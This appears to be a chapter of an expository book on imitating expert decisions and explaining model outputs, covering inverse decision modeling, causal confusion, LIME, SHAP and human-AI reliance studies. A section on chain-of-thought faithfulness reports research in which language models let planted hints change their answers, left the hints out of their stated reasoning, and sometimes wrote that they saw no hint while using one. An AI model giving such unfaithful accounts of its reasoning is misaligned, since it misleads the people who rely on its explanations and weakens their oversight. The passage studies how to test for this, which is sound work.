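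Nobody at the bank will believe that Anna is trying to lose money. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's aims all the time and often agree. They explain this by saying that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. These assumptions rule out the absurd rows. They help less in choosing between dislike of job changers and an exaggerated fear of default, since both are ordinary human failings. The bank could show Anna records in which job changers repay as well as anyone else. If she then drops the penalty, it was probably a mistake, though this assumes that people correct their mistakes when they see the evidence but keep their aims.

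A weighted sum has the same problem as a neural network. Anna's formula would add 0.2 points for each year in the job whichever explanation is correct. The formula only lets the bank see that she adds these points and ask her why.

#### Separating them with assumptions

A more elaborate parametric model can separate a person's aims from their mistakes if the builder fixes some of its parameters instead of inferring them all. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) calls the fixed parameters normative and the inferred ones descriptive. The computer looks for the descriptive values that bring the model's behaviour as close as possible to what the person did. For example, a hospital could specify how bad a wrong diagnosis is and infer how its doctors handle evidence.

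They tested this on simulated doctors. Half the patients have a disease, and each test is right 70 per cent of the time. The doctor loses 1 point for each test and 36 for a wrong diagnosis, and gains 10 for a correct one. After two positive results, the odds of disease are (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84 per cent. A third positive result raises it to 93 per cent, and an unbiased doctor in this simulation waits for that result before diagnosing the disease.

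Two of the simulated doctors diagnosed the disease after only two positive results, but for different reasons. One overreacted to the evidence. For instance, a doctor who treated the tests as 80 per cent accurate would think the probability of disease was 94 per cent by then. The other read the evidence correctly but needed less of it before stopping. When the costs were fixed at their true values, the method could distinguish the two doctors.

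Jarrett and colleagues then analysed the same behaviour in the conventional way, by assuming that both doctors were perfectly rational and inferring the loss each attached to a wrong diagnosis. The true loss was 3.6 times the gain from a correct diagnosis, but the estimates were 2.7 for the doctor who overreacted and 2.6 for the one who stopped early. The false assumption made both doctors appear less concerned about misdiagnosis than they were, and to almost the same degree, although they had made different mistakes.

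The method can also mistake a disagreement about values for a bias. This is likely if a hospital fixes the ratio at 3.6 and one of its doctors believes it should be 2.6. The problem matters for Jarrett and colleagues' analysis of real data from 1,737 patients in an Alzheimer's disease study. They gave every brain scan a cost of 1, valued reaching 90 per cent certainty at 2.5, and found that clinicians seemed less optimistic about the evidence when diagnosing women, people over 75 and carriers of a genetic risk factor. But clinicians might have ordered scans in much the same way if they thought certainty was worth more for those patients, and there is no independent measure of their beliefs to check against.

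Jarrett and colleagues sensibly present their parameters as an "as-if" reading of behaviour. The model avoids the ambiguity only to the extent that the fixed values are right. Still, the hospital can print those values for its doctors to dispute, whereas an imitation model does not represent aims and errors separately.

### The wrong cause

An imitation model can also predict an expert's action from something that accompanies the action but doesn't cause it. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a network that learns to drive from a camera inside the car. The camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking very well in the recordings, the network learns to brake when it is on. When the network is driving, however, the light comes on only after the network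 has braked, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian in the road. If the dashboard had been hidden during training, the network would have had to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations of five tasks, including driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop and playing the video game Pong. One network in each pair also received the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared in the video games as a small number on the screen. All the networks predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. But when they had to perform the tasks themselves, those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, the network given the previous action played worse than the other network, even though it predicted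 the held-out actions better.

Wang and colleagues had already found the same pattern in a realistic driving simulation, and de Haan and colleagues reproduce their figures. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than a network that didn't receive them. But when driving in the simulation, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269), needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied a lot. Wang and colleagues did not test why. The wrong-cause explanation fits their results well, but the paired networks provide stronger evidence for it because the researchers knew exactly what they had added.

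These failures can add to the compounding errors of behaviour cloning, but they arise because the network has learned the wrong rule even for familiar situations. The most common mistake may be to treat the expert's last action as the cause of the next one. A driver who is braking now was probably braking a moment ago, so a network that repeats the last action predicts well but never starts a new one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and addresses it using only recorded demonstrations. Centaur's tendency to predict a participant's choices from their earlier ones seems to be a related problem.

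De Haan and colleagues propose solving this problem by experiment. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then try different subsets on the task and keep the inputs that lead to good results. On the hill and hopping-robot tasks, this took only tens of attempts. They also tried asking the expert about the situations where the subsets disagreed most, which helped on those two tasks but not on the video games. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) experiment with the starting conditions instead, so they need neither the expert's help nor a measure of success. They demonstrated the method on two simple control problems, which are very different from decisions on a hospital ward.

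#### Two rules for the same loans

A model that makes one decision at a time can also learn the wrong cause. Suppose Anna refuses applicants with seasonal work because their income is unsteady. In her 2,000 past cases, all the seasonal workers applied through one broker, and no other applicants used that broker. A rule that refuses seasonal workers therefore fits her files exactly as well as a rule that refuses the broker's clients. If the broker then takes on teachers and seasonal workers start applying online, the two rules will give different decisions.

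| Application | "Refuse seasonal workers" | "Refuse the broker's clients" |
|---|---|---|
| Past: seasonal worker, through the broker | Refuse | Refuse |
| Past: permanent job, applied directly | Approve | Approve |
| New: permanent job, through the broker | Approve | Refuse |
| New: seasonal worker, applied directly | Refuse | Approve |

Both rules would get the same score in a test on held-out past cases. A network might learn either rule or a mixture of the two, and the bank would find out only when the network started refusing teachers.

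A parametric model shares this weakness. If being a seasonal worker through the broker lowers the log-odds by 3, the formula fits the data equally well whether it puts all 3 on seasonal work, all 3 on the broker, or 1.5 on each. But the builder can see a weight on the broker, ask Anna whether it makes sense, and remove it if she says she never looks at the broker. Since people describe their own policies badly, it is safer to show her a few invented applications from teachers who used the broker. This choice experiment is the kind of intervention that de Haan and colleagues recommend. Anna's answers to these cases would also help to train the network.

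### Reasons and unrecorded information

Two experts can give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose two doctors would both give a kidney to the younger of two patients. One expects the kidney to last longer in the younger patient, while the other thinks that patient deserves the chance to reach old age. If a new treatment makes the kidney last equally well in both patients, the first doctor may change her mind but the second won't. Their past decisions are identical, so no model trained only on those decisions can predict this difference. A choice experiment would reveal it if the designers thought to vary age and the kidney's expected survival separately.

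People's reasons often don't look like fixed weights. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues report interviews with 20 people who explained whom they would give a kidney to. The participants valued the patients' characteristics to different degrees and used rules of thumb to simplify the harder comparisons. Some changed their opinions, and some lacked confidence in their choices, for instance because they wanted more information. Twenty interviews can't establish how common this is, and what people say about their reasons may be wrong. But a record of only the final choices wouldn't distinguish confident answers from guesses.

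A weighted sum also leaves out most of this. It can average over a rule of thumb without representing it, as it did for Hoffman's counselling psychologist. If a participant wanted to know whether a patient had children and nobody told her, neither a weighted sum nor a black-box model can recover what she would have decided if she had known. When the expert has information that the files don't contain, the loss is part of the lens model's C term, and a more flexible model won't recover it. The readable model's list of factors only makes the missing information easier to notice.

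Moral choices can also be unstable. Boerstler and colleagues, in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), asked people the same questions about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers around 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision hard. Armstrong and Mindermann cite older evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. They describe a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which an argument for one view of what was rational sometimes led people to contradict their earlier opinion.

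Part of this instability is noise, which both kinds of model usefully smooth out. But a person who chooses the younger patient in the first five sessions and the older one in the last five may have thought about it and changed her mind. A model fitted to all ten answers would give each patient a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, which was never her view. The dates of the answers would show the pattern, but asking her about it would be better.

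### Change over time

A model's advice can influence the decisions that later become its training data. Take the applications with identical files that the bank's experts approved 70 per cent of the time, so that the program recommends approval for all of them. Suppose officers now accept the recommendation without thinking in a share f of these cases, and in the rest they decide for themselves and approve a share q. The share of approvals in the new records is

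f + (1 − f) × q

If f is 0.6 and q is still 0.7, the new records show 88 per cent approval. A model retrained on them will predict that 88 per cent of officers would approve these applicants, although no officer has become more favourable to them. If officers find that figure persuasive and follow the program in 80 per cent of cases, the next records will show 94 per cent approval. The minority who would have refused are disappearing from the data.

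Suppose a recession makes officers more cautious, and they approve only 30 per cent of these applicants when they decide independently. If they follow the program in 60 per cent of cases (f = 0.6), the records still show 72 per cent approval, and the retrained program still recommends approval. Once officers follow the program in more than half of these cases, its recommendation can never change, even if every officer deciding independently would refuse. If they follow it in 40 per cent of cases, the approval rate among those deciding independently has to fall below one in six before the recommendation changes.

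Refitting a formula to the same records reinforces the pattern in the same way. The rise from 70 to 88 per cent would add about 1.1 to the log-odds for these applicants. The bank could see from the weights that the formula had changed between versions, but not whether its officers had changed their policy or merely followed the program. To find out, it could hide the recommendation in a random tenth of cases until the officer had decided, and retrain only on those cases.

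Not retraining also has drawbacks. By 1982 the selectors at St George's had handed all the initial selection to the program, so views from the 1970s still determined who got an interview, and there were no fresh judgements to compare with them.

When an institution decides to change its policy, it can edit a formula directly, as Anna's bank could by deleting the term for job tenure. Changing a weight is just as easy. Suppose a transplant team's formula gives 0.4 points for each year a patient has waited, and the team decides waiting should count 50% more, so it raises the weight to 0.6. A patient who has waited five years gains 1 point, one who has waited two years gains 0.4, and the rest of the formula stays the same. Before the change takes effect, the team can list every pair of patients whose order would be reversed.

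With an imitation model, the team would have to supply new decisions. Suppose the training data contain 200 old decisions on one kind of close case, of which 10 per cent favoured the patient who had waited longer. The team adds ten new decisions that all favour that patient. The share rises only to 30 out of 210, or 14 per cent, so the retrained model will still favour the other patient. The team has to discard the old decisions, give them less weight or review them. It then has to check that retraining hasn't changed the model's answers on cases the new policy doesn't cover.

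Refitting the formula to the mixed data would cause the same trouble, so the formula's advantage is that the team can edit a weight by hand. After the edit, the formula no longer describes what the experts did, and the team should present it as its own choice of policy.

### When imitation is enough

None of this matters much if conditions stay the same and the expert's practice is itself the standard. Suppose a company trains a network to sort invoices into accounts as its chief accountant does. If she decides what belongs in each account, the right answer is whatever she would say, and the clerk who uses the program has little interest in her reasons. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that learning from the wrong cause does no harm while the model meets the same conditions as in training. Jarrett and colleagues, who want to understand behaviour, accept that a black box may do well if the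 purpose is only to replicate an expert's actions.

This reply is convincing for the invoices, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. At St George's, Franglen chose the selectors' practice as the standard, and that practice was unlawful. The bank's real standard is repayment, not Anna's practice. Kidney allocation is less clear, since there may be no better standard than human judgement. But if people revise their choices on reflection, their revised judgements are the ones worth copying, and a file of quick answers is a poor substitute.

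Even the accountant's company should check that conditions have stayed the same. Each month, she could sort 50 randomly chosen new invoices before seeing the program's answers. If their agreement fell from 95 to 85 per cent, one month's sample might not reveal the drop, but three or four months' samples combined probably would.

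## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

An explanation of a network's answer can be false, so the bank has to test it. Anna's formula doesn't need this test because the formula is itself the explanation, but people still misread its weights, usually by treating them as facts about Anna or about borrowers.

### Misreading a readable model

Suppose the bank adds a fourth factor to Anna's formula, years at the current address. For most applicants, this number is about the same as their years in the job. The builder fits the formula to one half of Anna's 2,000 files, then to the other half.

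| Files used | Weight on years in job | Weight on years at address | Points for 4 years of each | Points for 10 years in job, just moved house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Second half | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The two formulas give identical predictions for anyone whose two numbers match. Yet a manager would conclude that Anna cares about jobs after seeing only the first row, and about addresses after seeing only the second. The predictions differ substantially only for unusual applicants. If the other factors add up to −1 for someone with ten years in the job and a new address, the first formula gives a 65 per cent chance of approval and the second gives 38 per cent.

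Such swings are normal when factors are correlated. In a least-squares fit, a correlation of ρ between two factors multiplies the standard error of each weight by 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 3.2 when ρ is 0.95. The sum of the two weights doesn't have this problem, so the builder can safely report that four more years of both add about 0.8. To estimate each factor's separate effect, the bank would need cases in which the two factors differ, and it could invent some.

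A weight also describes only how an input affects the model's score, not how it affects the person's judgement. Adding a year in the job to the form raises the score by 0.2, but Anna may never look at that line. She may be responding instead to the warm references that long-serving employees tend to bring. Models that predict outcomes have the same limitation. If steady people both keep their jobs and repay their loans, persuading a restless borrower to stay in his job won't make him repay.

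Which factor is "most important" depends on the range over which each is measured. The result of Anna's formula changes by 4 points between incomes of 20,000 and 100,000, by 2.4 between debt shares of zero and 40 per cent, and by 2 between zero and ten years in the job, so income seems to matter most. But suppose the middle half of applicants have incomes of 42,000 to 56,000, debt shares of 10 to 30 per cent, and two to nine years in the job. Over those ranges the changes are 0.7, 1.2 and 1.4, which reverses the order. The ranking of gestational age and parents' wishes in the newborn surgery study also depended on the range. Anyone who publishes a ranking should include the ranges.

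The comparison of fellows and specialists in the life-support study was difficult because a less consistent group gets smaller logit weights. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, explained this effect with a simple model. Suppose an officer has an underlying inclination to approve, and approves when it passes some threshold:

inclination = α₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + σε

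Here ε is random variation of a standard size, and σ sets how large it is for this officer. It covers both inconsistency and responses to things that aren't in the files. The logit model can't measure the inclination itself, so it works in units of the random variation, and each weight it reports is

b = α / σ

If Anna's colleague Ben has the same α's as she does but twice the σ, his weights are half of hers, 0.025 for income and −0.03 for debt. For both officers, one percentage point of debt cancels out 1,200 of income, so ratios within each formula are safe to compare. Ben's smaller weights correctly describe how little his approval rate responds to the recorded factors, but they don't show that he cares less about debt than Anna does.

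Allison's example was the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists to associate professor. In separate logit models, each published article added 0.0737 to the log-odds of promotion for men and 0.0340 for women, which suggested that departments rewarded men about twice as much for the same work. But all the women's weights were smaller than the men's, which would also happen if unmeasured influences varied more among women. When Allison allowed for that, he found no statistically significant sex difference in the effect of articles. The estimates still differed, at 0.072 for men and 0.041 for women, so his analysis makes the difference doubtful but does not show that departments treated men and women alike.

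Even adding a factor to one officer's formula can change the other weights. Mood's *Logistic Regression* points out that omitted variables affect logit estimates even when they are unrelated to the factors in the model. If Anna also responds to whether an applicant has a guarantor, adding that factor would reduce the unexplained variation and make her weights on income and debt larger, although she decides the same way as before.

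### How LIME and SHAP work

A network has no such weights to misread, so a post-hoc method has to construct them. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a small weighted sum to the network's behaviour near one case. To explain a refusal, the computer makes many altered copies of the application and runs the network on each. It then looks for the weighted sum g that minimises

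Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

where f(z) is the network's answer for altered copy z. The multiplier π(z) is close to 1 for copies that resemble the real application and shrinks towards zero for distant ones. The weights of g, usually limited to a handful of factors, become the explanation. For text, the copies leave out words, and for images they grey out patches.

An explanation can expose faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The program had learned a quirk of the dataset, which could not be seen from its accuracy score.

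The explanation depends heavily on what counts as near. Suppose a network approves everyone with a debt share up to 35 per cent and refuses everyone above it, and an applicant has 30 per cent. If the copies range evenly from 27 to 33 per cent, the network approves them all, and the fitted weight on debt is zero. If they range evenly from 15 to 45 per cent, the fitted approval rate falls by 4.4 percentage points for each point of debt share. Both weights summarise their copies correctly, but neither shows the cutoff at 35 per cent. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the model is highly non-linear near the case. They suggest showing the user how well the weighted sum fits the copies, which would at least give a warning for the wider range.

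SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides up the difference between the network's answer for one person and its average answer. It uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised for sharing a joint gain among the members of a team. The computer starts with the average answer, reveals the person's factors one at a time, and records how much the expected answer moves at each step. Because the order matters, it averages over all possible orders:

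φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

In this formula, φᵢ is the amount credited to factor i, and M is the number of factors. The sum runs over every set S of the other factors. |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the expected answer when only the factors in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the factors in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

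With two factors there are only two orders. Suppose applicants divide equally into four kinds, and the network gives them these chances of approval.

| | Settled job | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Light debts | 90% | 90% |
| Heavy debts | 70% | 10% |

The average chance is 65 per cent. An applicant with heavy debts and a new job gets 10 per cent, so SHAP has to divide a fall of 55 points between the debts and the job. If the computer reveals the debts first, the expected chance drops from 65 to 40 per cent, and revealing the new job then lowers it to 10, so debt gets −25 and the job −30. If it reveals the job first, the chance drops to 50 and then to 10, so the job gets −15 and debt −40. Averaging the two orders gives −32.5 for debt and −22.5 for the job.

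The arithmetic is right, but an applicant could easily misread it. If he is told that his new job lowered his chance by 22.5 points, he may expect a settled job to raise it to about 33 per cent. In fact, a settled job would raise his chance to 70 per cent, and light debts would raise it to 90. The values also depend on the comparison group. If he is compared only with other heavily indebted applicants, whose average is 40 per cent, the value for his debts is 0 and the value for his job is −30.

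For a weighted sum with independent factors, Lundberg and Lee show that a factor's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from its average. This calculation put debt first in the bank's refusal letter. They also prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions add up to the prediction, a missing factor gets zero, and a factor's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the factor contributes the same or more. LIME's usual settings violate at least one of these properties.

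SHAP values are still hard to compute. With 30 factors there are more than a billion sets to consider, so programs estimate the values from a sample. Many programs also assume that the factors are independent and fill in the hidden ones from other people's files, which can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the job. The explanation then depends partly on how the network treats these applicants.

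### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

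Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four data sets. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk from seven factors, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the factors in partly opposite orders. With news articles, most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words at the same rank. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about patches of images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. When the researchers asked practitioners how they chose between conflicting explanations, 86 per cent of the answers were either a rule of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing.

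Disagreement alone doesn't show that any of the explanations is false. We can apply three of the methods by hand to Anna's formula, for the refused applicant with an income of 40,000, a debt share of 30 per cent and four years in the job. The averages are again 50,000, 20 per cent and six years.

| Method | Income | Debt share | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the weight itself) | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.20 |
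| Gradient times input (weight × value) | 2.0 | −1.8 | 0.8 |
| SHAP (weight × distance from average) | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

Each method puts a different factor first, and income helps the applicant in the second row but hurts him in the third. All nine numbers are true of the formula. The first row gives the effect of one more unit, the second compares him with someone who has zero of everything, and the third compares him with the average applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between methods is informative only if they share settings such as the baseline. A bank whose explanations conflict should check that these settings match before it blames the network or either method.

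Some changes in an explanation matter less to the applicant than they seem to. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced exact ages with age bands. In the worst condition, the SHAP values changed greatly but the predicted class stayed the same in 94 per cent of cases. The ranking of the factors barely moved, so showing applicants the ranking may be safer than showing them the values. But the ranking isn't always stable either, because running LIME again changed its ranking more than the age bands did.

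People can also make explanations of this kind misleading on purpose, so an auditor should produce her own instead of relying on the owner's.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that a well-known family of attribution methods can do no better than guessing at some questions about a model. The family includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which is one of the six methods Krishna and colleagues compared. These methods are complete, meaning that the attributions for a person add up to the difference between the model's answer and a baseline. They are also linear, meaning roughly that when a model is a sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

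A case with one factor illustrates the problem. Suppose four debt shares are equally common, and two networks give these chances of approval.

| Debt share | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 90% | 80% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Network B | 90% | 20% | 40% | 90% | 60% |

For an applicant with a debt share of 30 per cent, both networks give a 40 per cent chance, 20 points below average. Debt is the only factor, so any complete method that uses the average as its baseline must assign it −20 in both networks. Yet cutting his debt share to 20 per cent would double his chance under network A and halve it under network B. Any rule for interpreting "−20" would lead the applicant to the same conclusion about both networks, so he would be wrong about at least one.

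Network B treats debt unreasonably, but a bank that can't interpret its network can't rule out such behaviour in advance. The theorem covers models with many factors, as long as the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. For such models, complete and linear attributions alone can't guarantee that a user can work out how the answer would respond to a change in a factor.

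The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP values mislead on most real networks. It also doesn't cover infinitesimally small changes or models known to be weighted sums. In a weighted sum such as Anna's formula, if a debt share 10 points above average gets −0.6, the weight must be −0.06 per point. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a result about what a user can infer from the attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it more loosely, as showing that no method can combine completeness, linearity and a kind of faithfulness.

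They recommend choosing the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the example, one run at a debt share of 20 per cent is enough to distinguish network A from network B.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated factors, and proposes crediting groups of factors instead of individual ones. Group credit suits the applicant with heavy debts and a new job. Either problem alone would have left him with at least a 70 per cent chance, so it would be more honest to tell him that he was rejected because of the combination than to split the blame into 32.5 and 22.5.

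### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can write out its reasoning, often before it gives its answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. To test whether it is faithful, they add a hint to a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). They added hints such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, and found that these influenced models whose explanations never mentioned them.

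Reasoning models, which came later, write out long chains of thought before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models did. But according to Young, when Anthropic tested two of them in 2025 with six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using one.

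Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer. The five hints that consisted of added text caused 10,276 switches. A language model acting as judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. Model size made little difference.

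Models acknowledged 79 per cent of influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54 per cent of those presented as coming from the professor, and 36 per cent of those about an earlier answer. A bank's files are more likely to contain hints like the last two, such as a colleague's opinion or a previous decision, which models acknowledged less often.

These percentages change with the method of judging. A second method, which searched for key phrases and passed unclear cases to three other language models, gave 82.6 per cent overall. For the professor hint, it gave 97 per cent instead of 54. A model can write that a professor favours B, work through the problem and answer B without stating that the professor's view affected its answer, so the result depends on whether a mention alone counts as acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test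 and 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for acknowledgement.

Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. The sixth kind of hint only reordered the options, and the answer moved to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs, about 3 per cent. If 186 of the 650 switches after the earlier-answer hint were also accidental, and the model's reasoning in those runs never mentioned the hint, excluding them would raise the acknowledgement rate from 36 to about 50 per cent. Running each question several times without a hint would show how often answers change anyway.

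Young's most worrying result for decision support is that a model may acknowledge a hint only in its reasoning, where users may not see it. In a rough keyword count, about 87 per cent of reasoning traces referred to the hint, but only 29 per cent of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A loan officer who reads only the final answer could miss the decisive influence on it, so the bank should keep the full reasoning and test both the reasoning and the answer.

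Other researchers dispute what hint tests measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems right when an explanation correctly describes a calculation but leaves out what prompted the model to check it. The argument is much less persuasive when the hint reversed the answer, because a user who doesn't know about the hint can't discount it. Incomplete reasoning may still help someone looking for faults, but it doesn't fully explain why the model answered as it did.

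### Testing an explanation

The most direct test is to change the factor the explanation names and run the model again. If the network's refusal was "mainly because of debt", a lower debt share should raise the score considerably. The tester should also change factors the explanation doesn't mention, or the test can't reveal omissions. With a language model, the bank could add a sentence to an applicant's letter saying that his cousin, who works in banking, thinks he should get the loan. If that changes the recommendation, the model's stated reasons should mention the cousin's opinion.

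A true explanation can fail this test. Suppose a network refuses anyone who has either heavy debts or a recent default, and an applicant has both. He is still refused if the tester lowers only his debts or removes only the default, even though either is enough for refusal. The tester therefore has to try changing both together as well. Comparing scores instead of decisions also helps, because a factor can greatly affect the score without changing the decision. Unrealistic changes can make the results misleading. If the tester lowers the debt share on the form but leaves a letter describing the debts, the network is responding to a contradiction that may never have appeared in its training data.

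Another version of the test uses written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young describes, cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task. If damaging the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. But a model may also correct for an inserted mistake, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove this.

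Refitting on new samples tests whether an explanation is stable. The builder can draw 100 random samples of 1,500 from Anna's files, train a model on each, and count how often debt is still the main reason for the same refusal. For the formula with job and address, the two weights would move in opposite directions while their sum stayed the same. For a network, the builder should first run the explanation method several times on one trained copy, because LIME's random sampling can change the reasons by itself. If the reasons vary between copies, that may instead reflect real differences between the models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps the explanation method fixed and finds that models with matching predictions can still have different explanations. A stable explanation can still be false, since a method that always put income first would pass this test.

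A related test is to remove the factors that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model, and see whether accuracy falls more than it does after removing random factors. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that many popular methods did no better than random rankings on a benchmark of this kind. But retraining produces a new model. If that model can recover most of the information about job tenure from address history, removing tenure will hardly reduce accuracy, even if the original model relied on it. Krishna and colleagues note that the test is also impossible for anyone who can't retrain the model, which includes most of a vendor's customers.

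Finally, the builder can test the explanation method on models whose workings are known, starting with Anna's formula. The builder shouldn't use a method on the network if it can't recover the contributions in that formula. Passing is weak evidence, though, because attributions are easiest to interpret for weighted sums. The builder should add harder cases, such as a model whose output changes abruptly at 35 per cent debt, or one that penalises heavy debts only when combined with a new job. Even a method that handles all of these may fail on a pattern in the real network that the test cases didn't include.

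The same limit applies to hints planted in applicants' letters. If 100 planted hints change a language model's recommendation and all 100 appear in its stated reasons, the true omission rate for that kind of hint could still be about 3 per cent. The rate for other kinds of hint would remain unknown.

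## Checking that an explanation helps the user decide

An explanation can accurately describe the network and still not improve a loan officer's decisions. She may not read it, or she may find it so convincing that she stops looking for mistakes. To find out whether the explanations help, the bank has to compare what officers decide with and without them, rather than just ask officers whether they like them.

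### What to measure

The bank needs applications for which it knows the right answer, such as old loans that people did or didn't repay. It then measures how often officers alone, the system alone, and officers with the system's advice are right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines augmentation as people doing better with the system than alone, and synergy as the two together doing better than either the person or the system alone. If officers are right 70 per cent of the time, the system 85 per cent and the two together 80 per cent, there is augmentation but no synergy, and the officers would make fewer mistakes if they always followed the system's advice.

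An officer with advice can go wrong in two ways. Overreliance is following wrong advice when she could have known better, and underreliance is rejecting good advice. Experimenters usually count every wrong recommendation that people accept as overreliance, including those that nobody could have caught. For yes-or-no decisions, the two rates determine her accuracy:

accuracy = s × (1 − u) + (1 − s) × (1 − o)

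Here, s is the share of recommendations that are right, u is the share of right ones the user rejects, and o is the share of wrong ones the user accepts.

Suppose the system is right on 80 of 100 applications. One group of officers sees only its recommendations, and a similar group also sees explanations.

| | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 68 | 72 |
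| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Decisions that agree with the system | 78 | 86 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 78 |

The explanation raises agreement by eight points but leaves accuracy unchanged. Underreliance falls from 15 to 10 per cent, while overreliance rises from 50 to 70 per cent. The explanation makes the advice more persuasive but does not help the officers tell good advice from bad. A bank that measured only agreement or trust would wrongly conclude that the explanation helped.

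The test also has to include wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the diagnostic advice was correct. At the bank, a test like that would show accuracy rising from 85 to 90 per cent but not reveal the extra overreliance.

Persuasion is also easy to mistake for insight when the system is much more accurate than its users. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, and an explanation makes officers accept ten percentage points more of both its good and its bad advice, their accuracy rises by 9 − 1 = 8 points. A reassuring slogan that increased acceptance by the same amount would produce the same gain.

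### Explanations that persuade

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose cases on which people and the system were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from law school admission tests. Some worked alone, some saw the system's recommendation and its confidence in it, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was often highlighted words that LIME had picked out. After screening, about 100 people remained in each group.

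On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the system 84 per cent. People who saw the system's recommendation and confidence reached 89 per cent, better than either alone. Those who also saw the reasons for the recommended answer reached 88 per cent. Explanations brought no significant gain on this task or the other two. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the system was right and hurt them when it was wrong, much as in the bank's table. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because people could easily spot most of the system's mistakes there.

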